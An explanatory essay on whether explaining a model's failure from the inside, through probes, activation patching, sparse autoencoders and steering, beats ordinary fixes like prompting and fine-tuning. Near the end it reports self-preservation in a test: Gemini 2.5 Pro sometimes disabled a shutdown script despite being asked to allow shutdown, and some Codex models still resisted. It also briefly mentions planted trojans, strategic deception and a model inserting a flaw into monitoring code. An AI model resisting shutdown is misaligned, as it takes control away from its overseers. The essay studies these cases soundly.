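# Does explaining a model's failure from the inside help to fix it?

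## How a failure is explained from the inside, and how fixes are compared

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the explanation in the model's internal computations, by identifying which parts of the network, or which patterns of numbers inside it, cause a behaviour and how. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of the mechanism to predict its behaviour or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it better. Failure-targeted interpretability is the part of this research that starts from a known error, looks for its cause inside the network and usually proposes a repair.

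Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort messages from patients, and the model keeps marking urgent messages as routine when the worrying symptom comes after several polite opening lines. A researcher spends two months tracing the error to a few components in the middle of the network. Meanwhile, a colleague writes fifty such messages, labels them correctly and trains the model on them for an afternoon. The error goes away, which raises the question of what the researcher's explanation added.

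The explanation may have added nothing, or it may have supplied something that the fifty examples could not, such as a warning about other messages the model will get wrong. To tell which, we need to know something about what the researcher did in those two months, and we need a way to count the results of both methods by the same measure.

### The steps of a study

A language model is a neural network that performs a long series of arithmetic operations using numbers called weights, which are set during training. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and updates those lists layer by layer, until the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks process it at each position. The numbers the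 network computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each message, and anyone who has a copy of the model can record or overwrite them while it runs.

The researcher first needs messages on which the model fails and similar messages on which it succeeds. If the failing messages are also twice as long, any difference in the activations may reflect only length. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied a problem very close to the hospital's. They assembled 400 short patient cases, 144 with a hazard and 256 without. Three physicians labelled the cases independently and settled disagreements by consensus. After a first run, the team split the hazard cases into those the model caught and those it missed, and most of the later steps compare these two groups.

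A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher records the activations at one layer for every case, pairs them with the case's correct label (urgent or routine), and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Basu and colleagues did this at each of one model's 28 layers and scored every probe on cases left out of the fitting. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random urgent case above a random routine one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures ranking, whereas the share of emergencies the model catches depends on its threshold for calling a case urgent, so subtracting one from the other is not meaningful.

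A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses for other experiments to confirm.

Activation patching is the most common of those experiments. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a competent model completes with Rome and Paris. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activations at one chosen place in the model with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap across layers, positions and components shows where the difference between the two prompts affects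 the answer. Identifying the layers, heads or features responsible for a behaviour in this way is called localization. Ablation is a cruder method in which the researcher sets activations to zero or to their average and observes what the model can no longer do.

For a failure, the natural pair is a message that the model sorted correctly and a nearly identical one that it got wrong. Copying activations from the successful run into the failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If the right answer needs two heads working together, restoring either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still wrong, while damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough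 by itself, restoring one brings back the right answer, while damaging only one changes nothing. The results also apply only to the prompts in the experiment. A Colosseum–Louvre pair can't be used to identify components that both prompts use in the same way, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that measuring the effect or corrupting the prompt differently can change the results.

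After locating the part of the model involved in a failure, researchers still have to explain what that part does. To do this, they break it into pieces with some recognisable meaning. Single neurons are poor candidates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many thousands. They then read the texts on which a feature is most active and guess at a label, such as "medical emergency". Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has regularly treated such guesses as conclusions. They describe the proper procedure as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, describe the parts, test the description, and start again if it fails. A full mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that cause the behaviour and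 how they cause it. A post-hoc story can look equally convincing, but it fits only the failure already observed and supports no correct new prediction or successful intervention.

The researcher then intervenes, most simply by steering. This means averaging the activations over the cases the model got right, subtracting the average over those it got wrong, and adding the resulting direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs. Basu and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 10. One of their experiments is called activation patching, but it also used an averaged direction, so it is closer to steering. They also used an SAE to hold the twenty features most associated with hazards at their level in the cases where the model caught the hazard. Other researchers edit the model's weights or retrain only the part they have located.

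Basu and colleagues measured the effects of each intervention in the right way, reporting separately how many missed hazards it corrected and how many correct detections it disrupted.

### The ordinary fixes

The colleague with the fifty examples used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA takes less compute because it leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Data augmentation changes what the model is trained on by adding examples built to cover the cases it gets wrong. People can write or collect these examples, or have another model generate them. Prompting takes fewer resources than either fine-tuning or data augmentation because it only changes the model's instructions. The hospital might only need to add "Read to the end of the message before judging its urgency."

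These ordinary methods are the baselines that a new one must beat, and they have weaknesses of their own. Wong (2022), in *Interventions*, a set of lecture notes on debugging models, says that a fix should reliably give the right answer on the case in hand, correct similar cases, and leave distant ones alone. Wong warns that fine-tuning tends to overfit. The model learns the fifty messages too exactly, so it may still fail on the fifty-first or change its answers to unrelated ones. Mixing in the original training data helps with the second problem, if that data is still available. Fine-tuning on too few balanced examples can also leave a bias partly in place. Generated examples have to be varied and of good quality, and a generator needs plenty of data, which is often lacking for the rare group that the model handles badly.

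These methods require some idea of what is wrong, but not a look inside the network. The colleague had noticed the polite preambles by reading messages, and what they noticed is a kind of explanation. The dispute is over what looking inside the network adds to an explanation that anybody could form from outside.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object that researchers have been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods with one another and leaving out prompting and fine-tuning. They suggest asking, for example, whether steering with SAE features makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a targeted prompt or a small LoRA would. The methods have to be tested on the same failure in the same model, because a steering result from one model and a fine-tuning result from another don't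 show which method works better.

Matching the methods' access to labelled data is easier to get wrong. Probes and steering directions need labels, sometimes hundreds of them. A researcher with 400 labelled cases could have fine-tuned on them, so a baseline that gets none of them is at a disadvantage. Tuning effort has to match too. Someone who tries an intervention at 28 layers and five strengths will report the best of 140 versions, so they should also try more than one version of the competing prompt. Basu and colleagues tested a safety-minded addition to the prompt on only one of their two models and did not test fine-tuning, so their design can show whether steering corrects errors but not whether it does so better than training.

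The test cases must be held out, meaning that nobody has used them to fit a probe, compute a direction or choose a strength. Judging by their description of their methods, Basu and colleagues appear to have computed their main steering direction from all the caught and missed hazards and then counted corrections on those same hazards, which would make the intervention look more effective than it is. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a ten-step checklist for patching studies, which includes checking for this kind of leakage, recording how the model performs before any patch, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds, prompts and measures. A stricter test uses out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from those used for fitting. For the hospital, these might be messages from another clinic or in another language.

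An intervention also needs a random control, because a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction will flip some of its answers, a few of them from wrong to right. If a random change of the same size corrects as many errors as the researcher's intervention, the corrections come from the size of the change and don't support the explanation behind the intervention. Basu and colleagues ran such controls with random directions, random SAE features and random concepts.

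A comparison of fixes should also measure damage to other abilities. Orgad and colleagues ask for standard tests of unrelated skills before and after a component is changed, because a component that seems to govern one behaviour may contribute to many. Fine-tuning and new prompts should be tested the same way. Fixes also differ in who can use them. Steering requires access to activations, which companies that sell a model as a service often withhold from customers, while a customer can always rewrite the prompt.

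### When a repair does more harm than good

Even on the original task, an intervention that corrects most failures can leave the model worse. Let *p* be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, *f* the fix rate (the share of wrong outputs that the intervention corrects) and *b* the break rate (the share of right outputs that it spoils). Apply the intervention to every one of *N* cases. It corrects *N·p·f* of them and spoils *N·(1 − p)·b*, so the net gain is

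*N* × [*p·f* − (1 − *p*)·*b*].

This is positive only if *p·f* exceeds *b* − *p·b*. Moving the last term across gives *p*·(*f* + *b*) > *b*, and so

*p* > *b* / (*f* + *b*).

Suppose a hypothetical intervention fixes 60% of a model's errors and breaks 5% of its correct answers. It fixes as many answers as it breaks when the model's original error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%.

| Share wrong at first | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
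|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 35 | +145 |
| 10% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 7.7% | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 5% | 30 | 47 or 48 | −17 or −18 |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same boundary for systems in which one model call revises the output of another. An intervention raises accuracy only if its fix rate exceeds its break rate multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, an intervention with a break rate above one in nineteen therefore lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error.

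The calculation needs the same cases and the same rule for success before and after the intervention. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a rise from 700 correct answers to 720 could mean 20 corrections and no new errors, or 120 corrections and 100 new errors. That difference would matter to a hospital. Reitich also warns that rates measured on one mixture of cases may not hold for another. The share of cases the model gets wrong often changes even more. Researchers like test sets with equal numbers of failures and successes because they make comparisons easy. On 500 of each, the hypothetical intervention would fix 300 failures and break 25 successes, but it would do net harm in a hospital where the model errs on one message in twenty.

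Every method, including prompting and fine-tuning, has its own fix rate and break rate, and the ranking of methods can depend on *p*. For example, fine-tuning might fix 90% of wrong answers and break 8% of right ones, while an internal edit fixes 50% and breaks 1%. If 30% of answers are wrong to begin with, fine-tuning yields a net gain of 214 correct answers per thousand, and the edit yields 143. If only 5% are wrong, fine-tuning causes a net loss of 31 per thousand, while the edit gains about 15. If understanding the mechanism does allow more precise repairs, as advocates of "surgical" intervention hope, the break rate should be lower, and this will matter most in models that already do well.

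An intervention that does more harm than good when applied to every case can still help if it is applied only to selected cases, provided enough of those cases are failures. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the correct answers. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, it flags 40 errors and 95 correct answers, so almost 30% of the flagged cases are wrong. If the intervention corrects 60% of the errors it is applied to and spoils 5% of the correct answers, it now corrects 24 answers and spoils about 5. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out that this kind of selection has to be compared with both leaving every answer alone and changing every answer. It can do better than changing nothing but worse than changing everything if it holds back too many useful corrections.

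Zhang also allows harm to be weighted more heavily than repair. If one spoiled answer does as much harm as five corrections do good, *b* in the rule becomes 5*b*, and break-even for the invented intervention rises from 7.7% to about 29%. That weight is not excessive in triage, where the spoiled answer may concern an emergency that the model used to catch.

### Four things an explanation might deliver

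Repair is only one of the things people want from an explanation. Orgad and colleagues sort the uses by whether they change a model's outputs, the decisions of people who deploy it, or how developers build future systems. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, control, prediction and better training among the field's goals. Four possible benefits follow from these lists, and each needs its own test.

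For repair the test is the one above, fix rate and break rate against the ordinary methods.

Prediction means saying which untried inputs will fail. If the researcher finds that the hospital's model gives too much weight to the opening lines, the model should also fail on messages that open with an insurance number and an address, however rude they are. The researcher's predictions are compared with the guesses of a person who has only read the failing messages.

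A detector flags a probable failure as it happens, so that a nurse can read the message. It can be useful even if nobody knows how to correct the model. A probe may be enough, since a detector needs only a reliable correlation with failure, whether or not the model uses the information. The detector has to outperform a classifier that reads only the message text, or a second model that checks the first one's answer.

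Help with later models is the hardest kind to measure. When the hospital replaces its model next spring, it can still train the new one on the fifty examples, but a list of components will describe a network it no longer uses. An explanation helps with the new model only if that model has a similar mechanism, or if the explanation taught its developers something about training that they would not otherwise have learned. In the second case, the baseline is what the developers would have done without the explanation, which no one can observe directly.

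## The sceptical view that an explanation must beat the ordinary fix

Some researchers would say that the hospital's researcher wasted those two months. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT who worked on interpretability, expressed this doubt as a parable in *EIS II*, the second post in his 2023 *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. The parable is based on a real incident from 2015, when users found that one of Google's image classifiers often labelled Black people as gorillas. In Casper's version, an expert called Alice finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and she publishes five kinds of evidence for her account of how they work. When someone else edits the model as her account suggests, it begins to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people are in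 it. He suggests making the data more representative and retraining the model, which mostly solves the problem without side effects.

Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable is no evidence that new data works better than an edit. It illustrates the rule that engineers should judge every way of describing or repairing a model by its results, with no extra credit for methods that are difficult or interesting. Orgad and colleagues' complaint about grading on a curve repeats a phrase Casper used three years earlier. In the opening post of his series, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, Casper (2023) pointed to a large gap between interpretability research and engineering. If the research is meant to help make highly capable AI safe, he asked, shouldn't it already be producing more useful tools?

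Casper wanted the field to do better, but two years later Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that it should shrink. Google DeepMind had just cut back its work on SAEs, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for more interpretability research and hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. When DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering, Dan Hendrycks commented under the announcement that anyone could have foreseen this. He had left interpretability out of his own list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety for that reason.

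### The argument in five steps

The sceptical case, assembled from these writings, runs as follows:

1. People study a failure in order to remove it.
2. Ordinary methods remove failures without explaining them.
3. An explanation is therefore worth only what it adds to those methods.
4. So far, explanations have added little.
5. Researchers should therefore put their effort elsewhere.

The first three steps of the engineering standard come mostly from Casper, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue most strongly for the last two. The standard is demanding. Suppose the hospital colleague's fifty examples correct 80 of 100 held-out failures, and adding the researcher's edit raises this to 84 with no extra damage. The standard then credits the two months of tracing with only four corrections, to be weighed against the time spent, even if the edit would have corrected 70 failures by itself.

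### Reasons to explain a failure that nobody can repair

The first step leaves out prediction and detection, which can be useful even without a repair. Amodei mentions other uses, which are explaining a decision when the law requires it and helping scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences better than people can.

Casper counts an interpretability tool as useful if it helps people predict how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, control the model through edits, or replace it with something simpler. A sceptic can therefore accept that explanations have purposes other than repair and still require them to beat the ordinary ways of predicting or detecting failures. The only exception is when the explanation itself is required, for example by a legal duty to give reasons. But such duties are a weak justification for most mechanistic research, because a patient or a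 judge would have little use for a list of attention heads.

### What the ordinary fix does to the failure

A reader pointed out under *EIS II* that Google, unlike Bob, stopped its classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla, and was still doing so in 2018. This removed the offensive labels, along with every correct label on a photograph of a gorilla, but did not require the classifier to get better at telling people from gorillas. Fine-tuning can hide a failure less obviously, by suppressing it on the kinds of input used in training while its cause remains in the network.

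The sceptic can answer that ordinary testing reveals the flaw in Google's fix, since testers can show the classifier some gorillas and count the wrong answers. Edits based on a mechanism need the same check, as Alice's did. This answer is good when testers know what to look for, but weaker when the remaining failure appears only on inputs nobody has thought to try, as Casper concedes. He warns that test sets can miss overfitting, bias and deception, and can even reward them, and he considers open-ended evaluation the main value of interpretability tools.

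Another weakness in the claim is that its second step is too strong. Bob, like the hospital colleague, did explain the failure, but from outside the network. This helps the sceptics, who need only say that an adequate explanation seldom has to come from inside. The parable fits that version better.

### Failures with no corrective data

Bob knew which failure to correct and which people were missing from the data. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that developers are often not in this position. Measures of bias and fairness always test for known attributes, such as gender, but developers may be unable to obtain data on the attribute, or may not have anticipated the bias at all. If nobody at the hospital had noticed the polite opening lines, nobody would have written the fifty messages. In that case, an explanation that revealed the pattern would deserve credit for the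 whole repair, even if the repair was ordinary fine-tuning.

Sceptics can accept this and still ask for a comparison with other ways to find unknown failures, such as searching for inputs that break the model. Casper and his colleagues built a test for this, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). They planted twelve trojans in an image classifier, each a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. A trigger need not appear in any existing dataset, so testers can't rely on finding it among the examples that the model gets wrong. People then tried to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test, using nine tools that generate images meant to reveal it. Even with the better tools, they chose the right answer less than half the time on average. Researchers can therefore apply the engineering standard where no corrective dataset exists, although these results concern image classifiers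 and tools from 2023.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the standard that an explanation must beat the ordinary fix. Work on a model's internals has disadvantages that methods working from outside avoid. The paper argues that if researchers must beat those methods at every stage, the projects that survive may not be the ones that produce understanding. This is a fair warning about using the standard to choose early research, but it is a weaker defence of a finished explanation of a particular failure. If that explanation leads to no better repair, prediction or detector, it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish it from a post-hoc story.

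### The record so far

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and support this with five cases.

| Technique | Early promise | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation: pictures of what activates a neuron | Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and typical pictures are hard to read |
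| Saliency maps: highlighting the parts of an input that matter most | The highlights often looked right to people | The maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values |
| Labelling a neuron in the language model BERT by the sentences that activate it most | The sentences had a clear pattern | The pattern vanished on another dataset |
| Tracing a task in DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | Researchers found components that seemed to be involved | The work took months, and the components did worse after a slight change of format |
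| SAEs | Researchers hoped for a small set of readable features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

These cases give good reason to distrust a convincing explanation. They are weaker evidence that explanations lose to ordinary fixes, because none of the five tests a repair. Only the SAE case includes a comparison with a simpler method, and that comparison measured detection. Saliency maps also do not describe a model's internal parts. Benchmarks that compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning are more direct evidence.

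Before Anthropic published a large SAE paper in May 2024, Casper listed ten things it might do and gave each a probability. As he reported in *EIS XIII*, the paper did the three he had thought likely, at 99%, 95% and 80%, all of them demonstrations. It did none of the seven he had put at 25% or less, which included matching existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. His scoring rule amounts to subtracting the sum of his probabilities from the number of things the paper did. The score was −0.74, which means the paper did less than he had predicted.

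That total is the number of successes minus the sum of his probabilities, 3 − 3.74, so the paper fell less than one success short of his forecast. Three out of ten sounds worse because he had included several long shots.

Casper's more serious objection was that Anthropic had not run the comparisons. When a commenter suggested that the paper's steering examples were a practical task, Casper replied that the researchers should have chosen the edits in advance and then tried to make them with SAEs, and that they had not compared their edits with any other method. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, since an SAE needs a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit. Another commenter thought it valuable to learn whether the technique worked on large models at all, which outsiders could not have tested. Both points are reasonable, but without a comparison we can't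 say whether SAEs do better or worse than other methods.

People inside the field have made similar admissions. Orgad and colleagues report growing concern that much of the work has had no practical effect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a case where elaborate tools were useless but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked. That simple method still reads the model's internals, so the case is evidence against complicated explanations more than against looking inside. Casper later acknowledged at least one success, though it did not involve repairing a failure. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, which Casper thought would have been hard to do another way.

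### Whether a poor record is a reason to leave

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a comment under Casper's opening post that useful tools might be missing for several reasons. Researchers might have a clear plan that depends on components they haven't built yet, or only a rough idea that this sort of work must help eventually. Or they might be in the field because it is interesting or prestigious. Greenblatt would not worry much about the missing tools if most researchers had a clear plan, but he thought the rough idea was very common and could lead them to use their effort poorly.

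When Casper asked for an example of a clear plan, Nanda and another commenter offered Anthropic's work on superposition. Superposition is the way a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons, which stops researchers from reading the neurons one by one. SAEs were an attempt to solve that problem. A sceptic can point out that DeepMind tried SAEs and then reduced its investment in them. That makes it harder to ask for more patience on the same grounds, although one disappointing component doesn't refute the plan.

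A reader of *EIS II* compared interpretability with electric cars, which were once worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise. The comparison shows that being lenient with a young technology can be worthwhile, but not how often, because the reader chose one that succeeded. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford makes a better case. He allows that it may be reasonable to wait and see while improving models by trial and error, but says that anyone who does so should hope that somebody else is working on the theory. Even a sceptic in the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, who considers current work far from useful, finds it hard to be confident that a new field will fail. Benefits that arrive only with later models would not show up in a record of present repairs.

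Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason to expect that explaining models from the inside will never bring the hoped-for benefits. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these tend to be the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

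The argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model, but weaker against an explanation of one failure. The explanation "the model gives too much weight to the opening lines" is short, and it could be true and useful even though it omits nearly everything else the hospital's model does. The point about rare cases still applies, because a failure is often an exception itself, and an explanation drawn from typical failing messages may miss the unusual ones.

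The conclusion also depends on where the effort would go instead. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask everyone to stop, and Casper regards exploratory work as necessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Representation engineering also works on activations, as does the related method of steering, so they object specifically to explanations built up from small parts. By Casper's rule, representation engineering must also beat prompting and fine-tuning, but their article doesn't make that comparison.

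### What would change a sceptic's mind

In his replies to commenters, Casper in effect asked researchers to choose a failure before looking for convenient features, use an explanation to repair it, and do at least as well as people using fine-tuning and other established methods. Later in 2024, he gave a 60% chance that the next major SAE paper from a leading company would show a competitive repair of a harmful behaviour represented in the SAE's training data, and a 15% chance that it would show one for a behaviour clearly absent from that data. The second result would impress a sceptic much more, because it would suggest that the method can deal with failures nobody had prepared it for.

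In the hospital case, the researcher could also beat the colleague without making a better edit. The researcher might use the explanation to find a class of dangerous messages that the colleague had missed in the same amount of search time. Even if the colleague then wrote the training examples, a sceptic would have to credit the explanation with the result.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaints imply such a test, though they don't set one themselves. One successful repair in a small model would probably not persuade them. They would want explanations that still hold when the dataset or task format changes, that cover exceptions as well as typical cases, and that don't take experts months to produce for each new failure.

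## The practical view that explanations should be judged by measured tasks

Some interpretability researchers accept much of this criticism but have stayed in the field. They want to test explanations on measured tasks, and they expect some to succeed. Orgad and colleagues propose such tests as a standard for judging research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, turns this standard into a strategy for choosing what to work on.

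### What counts as acting on an explanation

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide people's actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings. The hospital's researcher might conclude that the model gives too much weight to opening lines, and recommend training it on messages with polite openings. The colleague has already written fifty such messages, so the finding doesn't change what anyone does.

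Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "This could make triage safer" scores low, while naming the layer, direction and strength for steering scores high. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action works. It ranges from an untested suggestion to systematic measurement of an outcome that matters outside interpretability. A study can score high on concreteness but low on validation if it gives exact instructions that nobody has tried.

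Research that scores low on both dimensions can still be valuable. A 2021 paper by Mor Geva and others described the MLP blocks of a language model as a memory that links patterns in the text to stored information. Orgad and colleagues rate that paper low on both, yet it prompted later work on finding and editing facts inside models.

Orgad and colleagues think too little research in the field goes further. At least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough in 21.8% of the papers submitted to a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The figure is only a rough guide, since one strict reviewer is enough to flag a paper, and an unflagged paper may still be useless. But the people who submitted papers had chosen a workshop on this theme, so the share in the whole field could well be higher. Orgad and colleagues also cite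 a 2024 study by Marius Mosbach and others, which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually don't credit those papers with any change to how people train, design or evaluate models.

### Four criteria for a repair

Orgad and colleagues partly blame the field's incentives for "grading on a curve", the habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, but interpretability has few that researchers agree on. Conferences accept papers for a novel method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Orgad and colleagues propose four criteria for research that changes a model's outputs.

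| Criterion | What researchers must show | What this could mean in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative utility | The method does better than prompting or fine-tuning on ordinary measures such as accuracy | The edit corrects more errors than training on the fifty messages, without spoiling more right answers |
| Faithfulness | Changing the identified components has the effects that the explanation predicts | Weakening the components makes the opening lines matter less to the model's verdict |
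| Generalization | The finding holds for other random seeds, inputs, architectures or model sizes, without a new search | The same explanation holds for messages from another clinic |
| Specificity | The components explain the behaviour better than others would, and changing them leaves unrelated behaviour alone | The edit doesn't affect how the model handles requests for appointments |

Only comparative utility compares the repair with the ordinary fixes, and a repair can meet it even if the explanation is wrong. Suppose the researcher's edit simply makes the model call more messages urgent, whatever their opening lines. If the model had been missing many emergencies and raising few false alarms, the edit might do better than fine-tuning, but a test of faithfulness would show that the explanation about opening lines did not account for the improvement. An accurate explanation can also lead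 to an edit that does worse than a new prompt, so a study that reports only faithfulness or only comparative utility does not settle the other.

When an explanation is meant for a model's users, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether it improves those users' decisions. This usually requires experiments with human subjects. Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations don't reliably help.

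### Giving up on complete reverse-engineering

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gives several reasons for abandoning complete reverse-engineering, which it considers still far out of reach. Superposition mixes concepts within and across layers. Modern models reason at length, call tools and hold long conversations, and random choices affect each word they produce, so there is far more to explain than a single next word. When researchers disable one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes the results of ablation and patching harder to interpret. SAEs also fail to capture some of what is in the activations, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away.

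The team's impression is that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the structure but little on the tail. The team thereby concedes part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that short explanations leave out rare cases. It replies that incomplete understanding has already been useful, and that complete reverse-engineering is one bet among several and might still succeed with more time and investment. A single failure is probably easier to explain if it comes from the structure than if it comes from the tail. A general tendency to overweight opening lines could belong to the structure, while a mistake about one drug name may come from the tail.

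The team's work on SAEs in 2024 also changed how it measures progress. It had hoped that SAEs would turn any set of activations into something people could read. To judge a new version, the team replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, measured how much worse the model's predictions got, and compared versions that used the same small number of features. Some new designs scored better. But a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what an SAE with a smaller error would let anyone do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

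The team learned more once it asked what SAEs could be used for. SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers could already name, so the team cut back its work on SAEs. This is one group's recollection, and we don't know what the team would have learned if it had kept improving its scores. The account is still credible because the team admits that it misdirected months of its own work. It also shows that measured tasks can count against a tool that researchers have invested in heavily.

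### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

A proxy task has a measurable outcome and is chosen because success on it would show progress towards a larger goal. Google DeepMind calls the larger goal a North Star and connects it to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Researchers are meant to ask whether success on the task would really make them believe they had come closer to the goal, which a good reconstruction score would not do.

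Projects driven by curiosity also have to end in such a task. The team allows about two weeks of free exploration, then looks for an objective check on what it found. The evidence shouldn't be stated only in the field's own terms. For example, claiming that an SAE feature matters causally and seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker than showing that steering with a direction built from test-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often.

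Researchers should then try the simplest methods first and turn to something more complicated only when those fail. The team lists prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem) as simple methods.

The team followed this rule when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In the test, a model solving maths problems on a computer learns that the machine will shut down before the problems are finished. The model can prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes does so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, and the model then complied every time.

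Researchers documented this failure, explained it, made a correct prediction and found a repair, all without looking inside the network. A sceptic could fairly count this as a success for ordinary methods. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models still occasionally resisted with the same instruction in place. The DeepMind team could only guess why, since it had no access to those models' internals.

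### Where the practical view parts from the other two

Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research have no decisive evidence yet that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives. Unlike the sceptics, they think targeted repairs have a real chance of succeeding, although they describe such repairs as not yet fully practical. Their reasons are that hallucinations and bias persist as models grow, that tests from outside can detect these failures without revealing their causes, and that retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults. These are reasons to compare interpretability methods with the alternatives, but they don't show which will do better.

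Google DeepMind also asks less of some explanations than a sceptic would. Researchers who claim to have a better method must compare it with baselines, but for those who claim to understand a phenomenon that matters for safety, correct and non-trivial predictions are mostly enough. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives an example of why such understanding could matter. Suppose a company catches its model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may just have been confused, and Nanda doubts that anyone will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists this kind of investigation among the main ways interpretability could help. The explanation would be worth having even if the company then fixed the model by ordinary retraining.

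The lower requirement is reasonable when the explanation itself informs a decision, but it is too lenient if researchers no longer have to ask what someone without access to the model's internals would have predicted. In the shutdown case, someone who read only the model's text made the correct prediction. A study of the internals that reached the same prediction would at most have added confidence.

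Supporters of long-term research would give an explanation more time to prove useful. The DeepMind team wants its work to bring benefits within about ten years, and it thinks research with regular feedback makes faster progress even towards distant goals. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs, but the team doesn't want all of it to stop. Orgad and colleagues are more permissive. They ask the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, but they don't require each project to be useful at once. They also count better performance as a worthwhile goal, whereas the DeepMind team is mainly concerned with safety.

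### When a task stops tracking the goal

People who try to raise a measure often find ways to do so without improving what it was supposed to measure. Google DeepMind accepts that this problem, known as Goodhart's law, applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep checking whether a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on different kinds of input, and to change the task when it is no longer useful.

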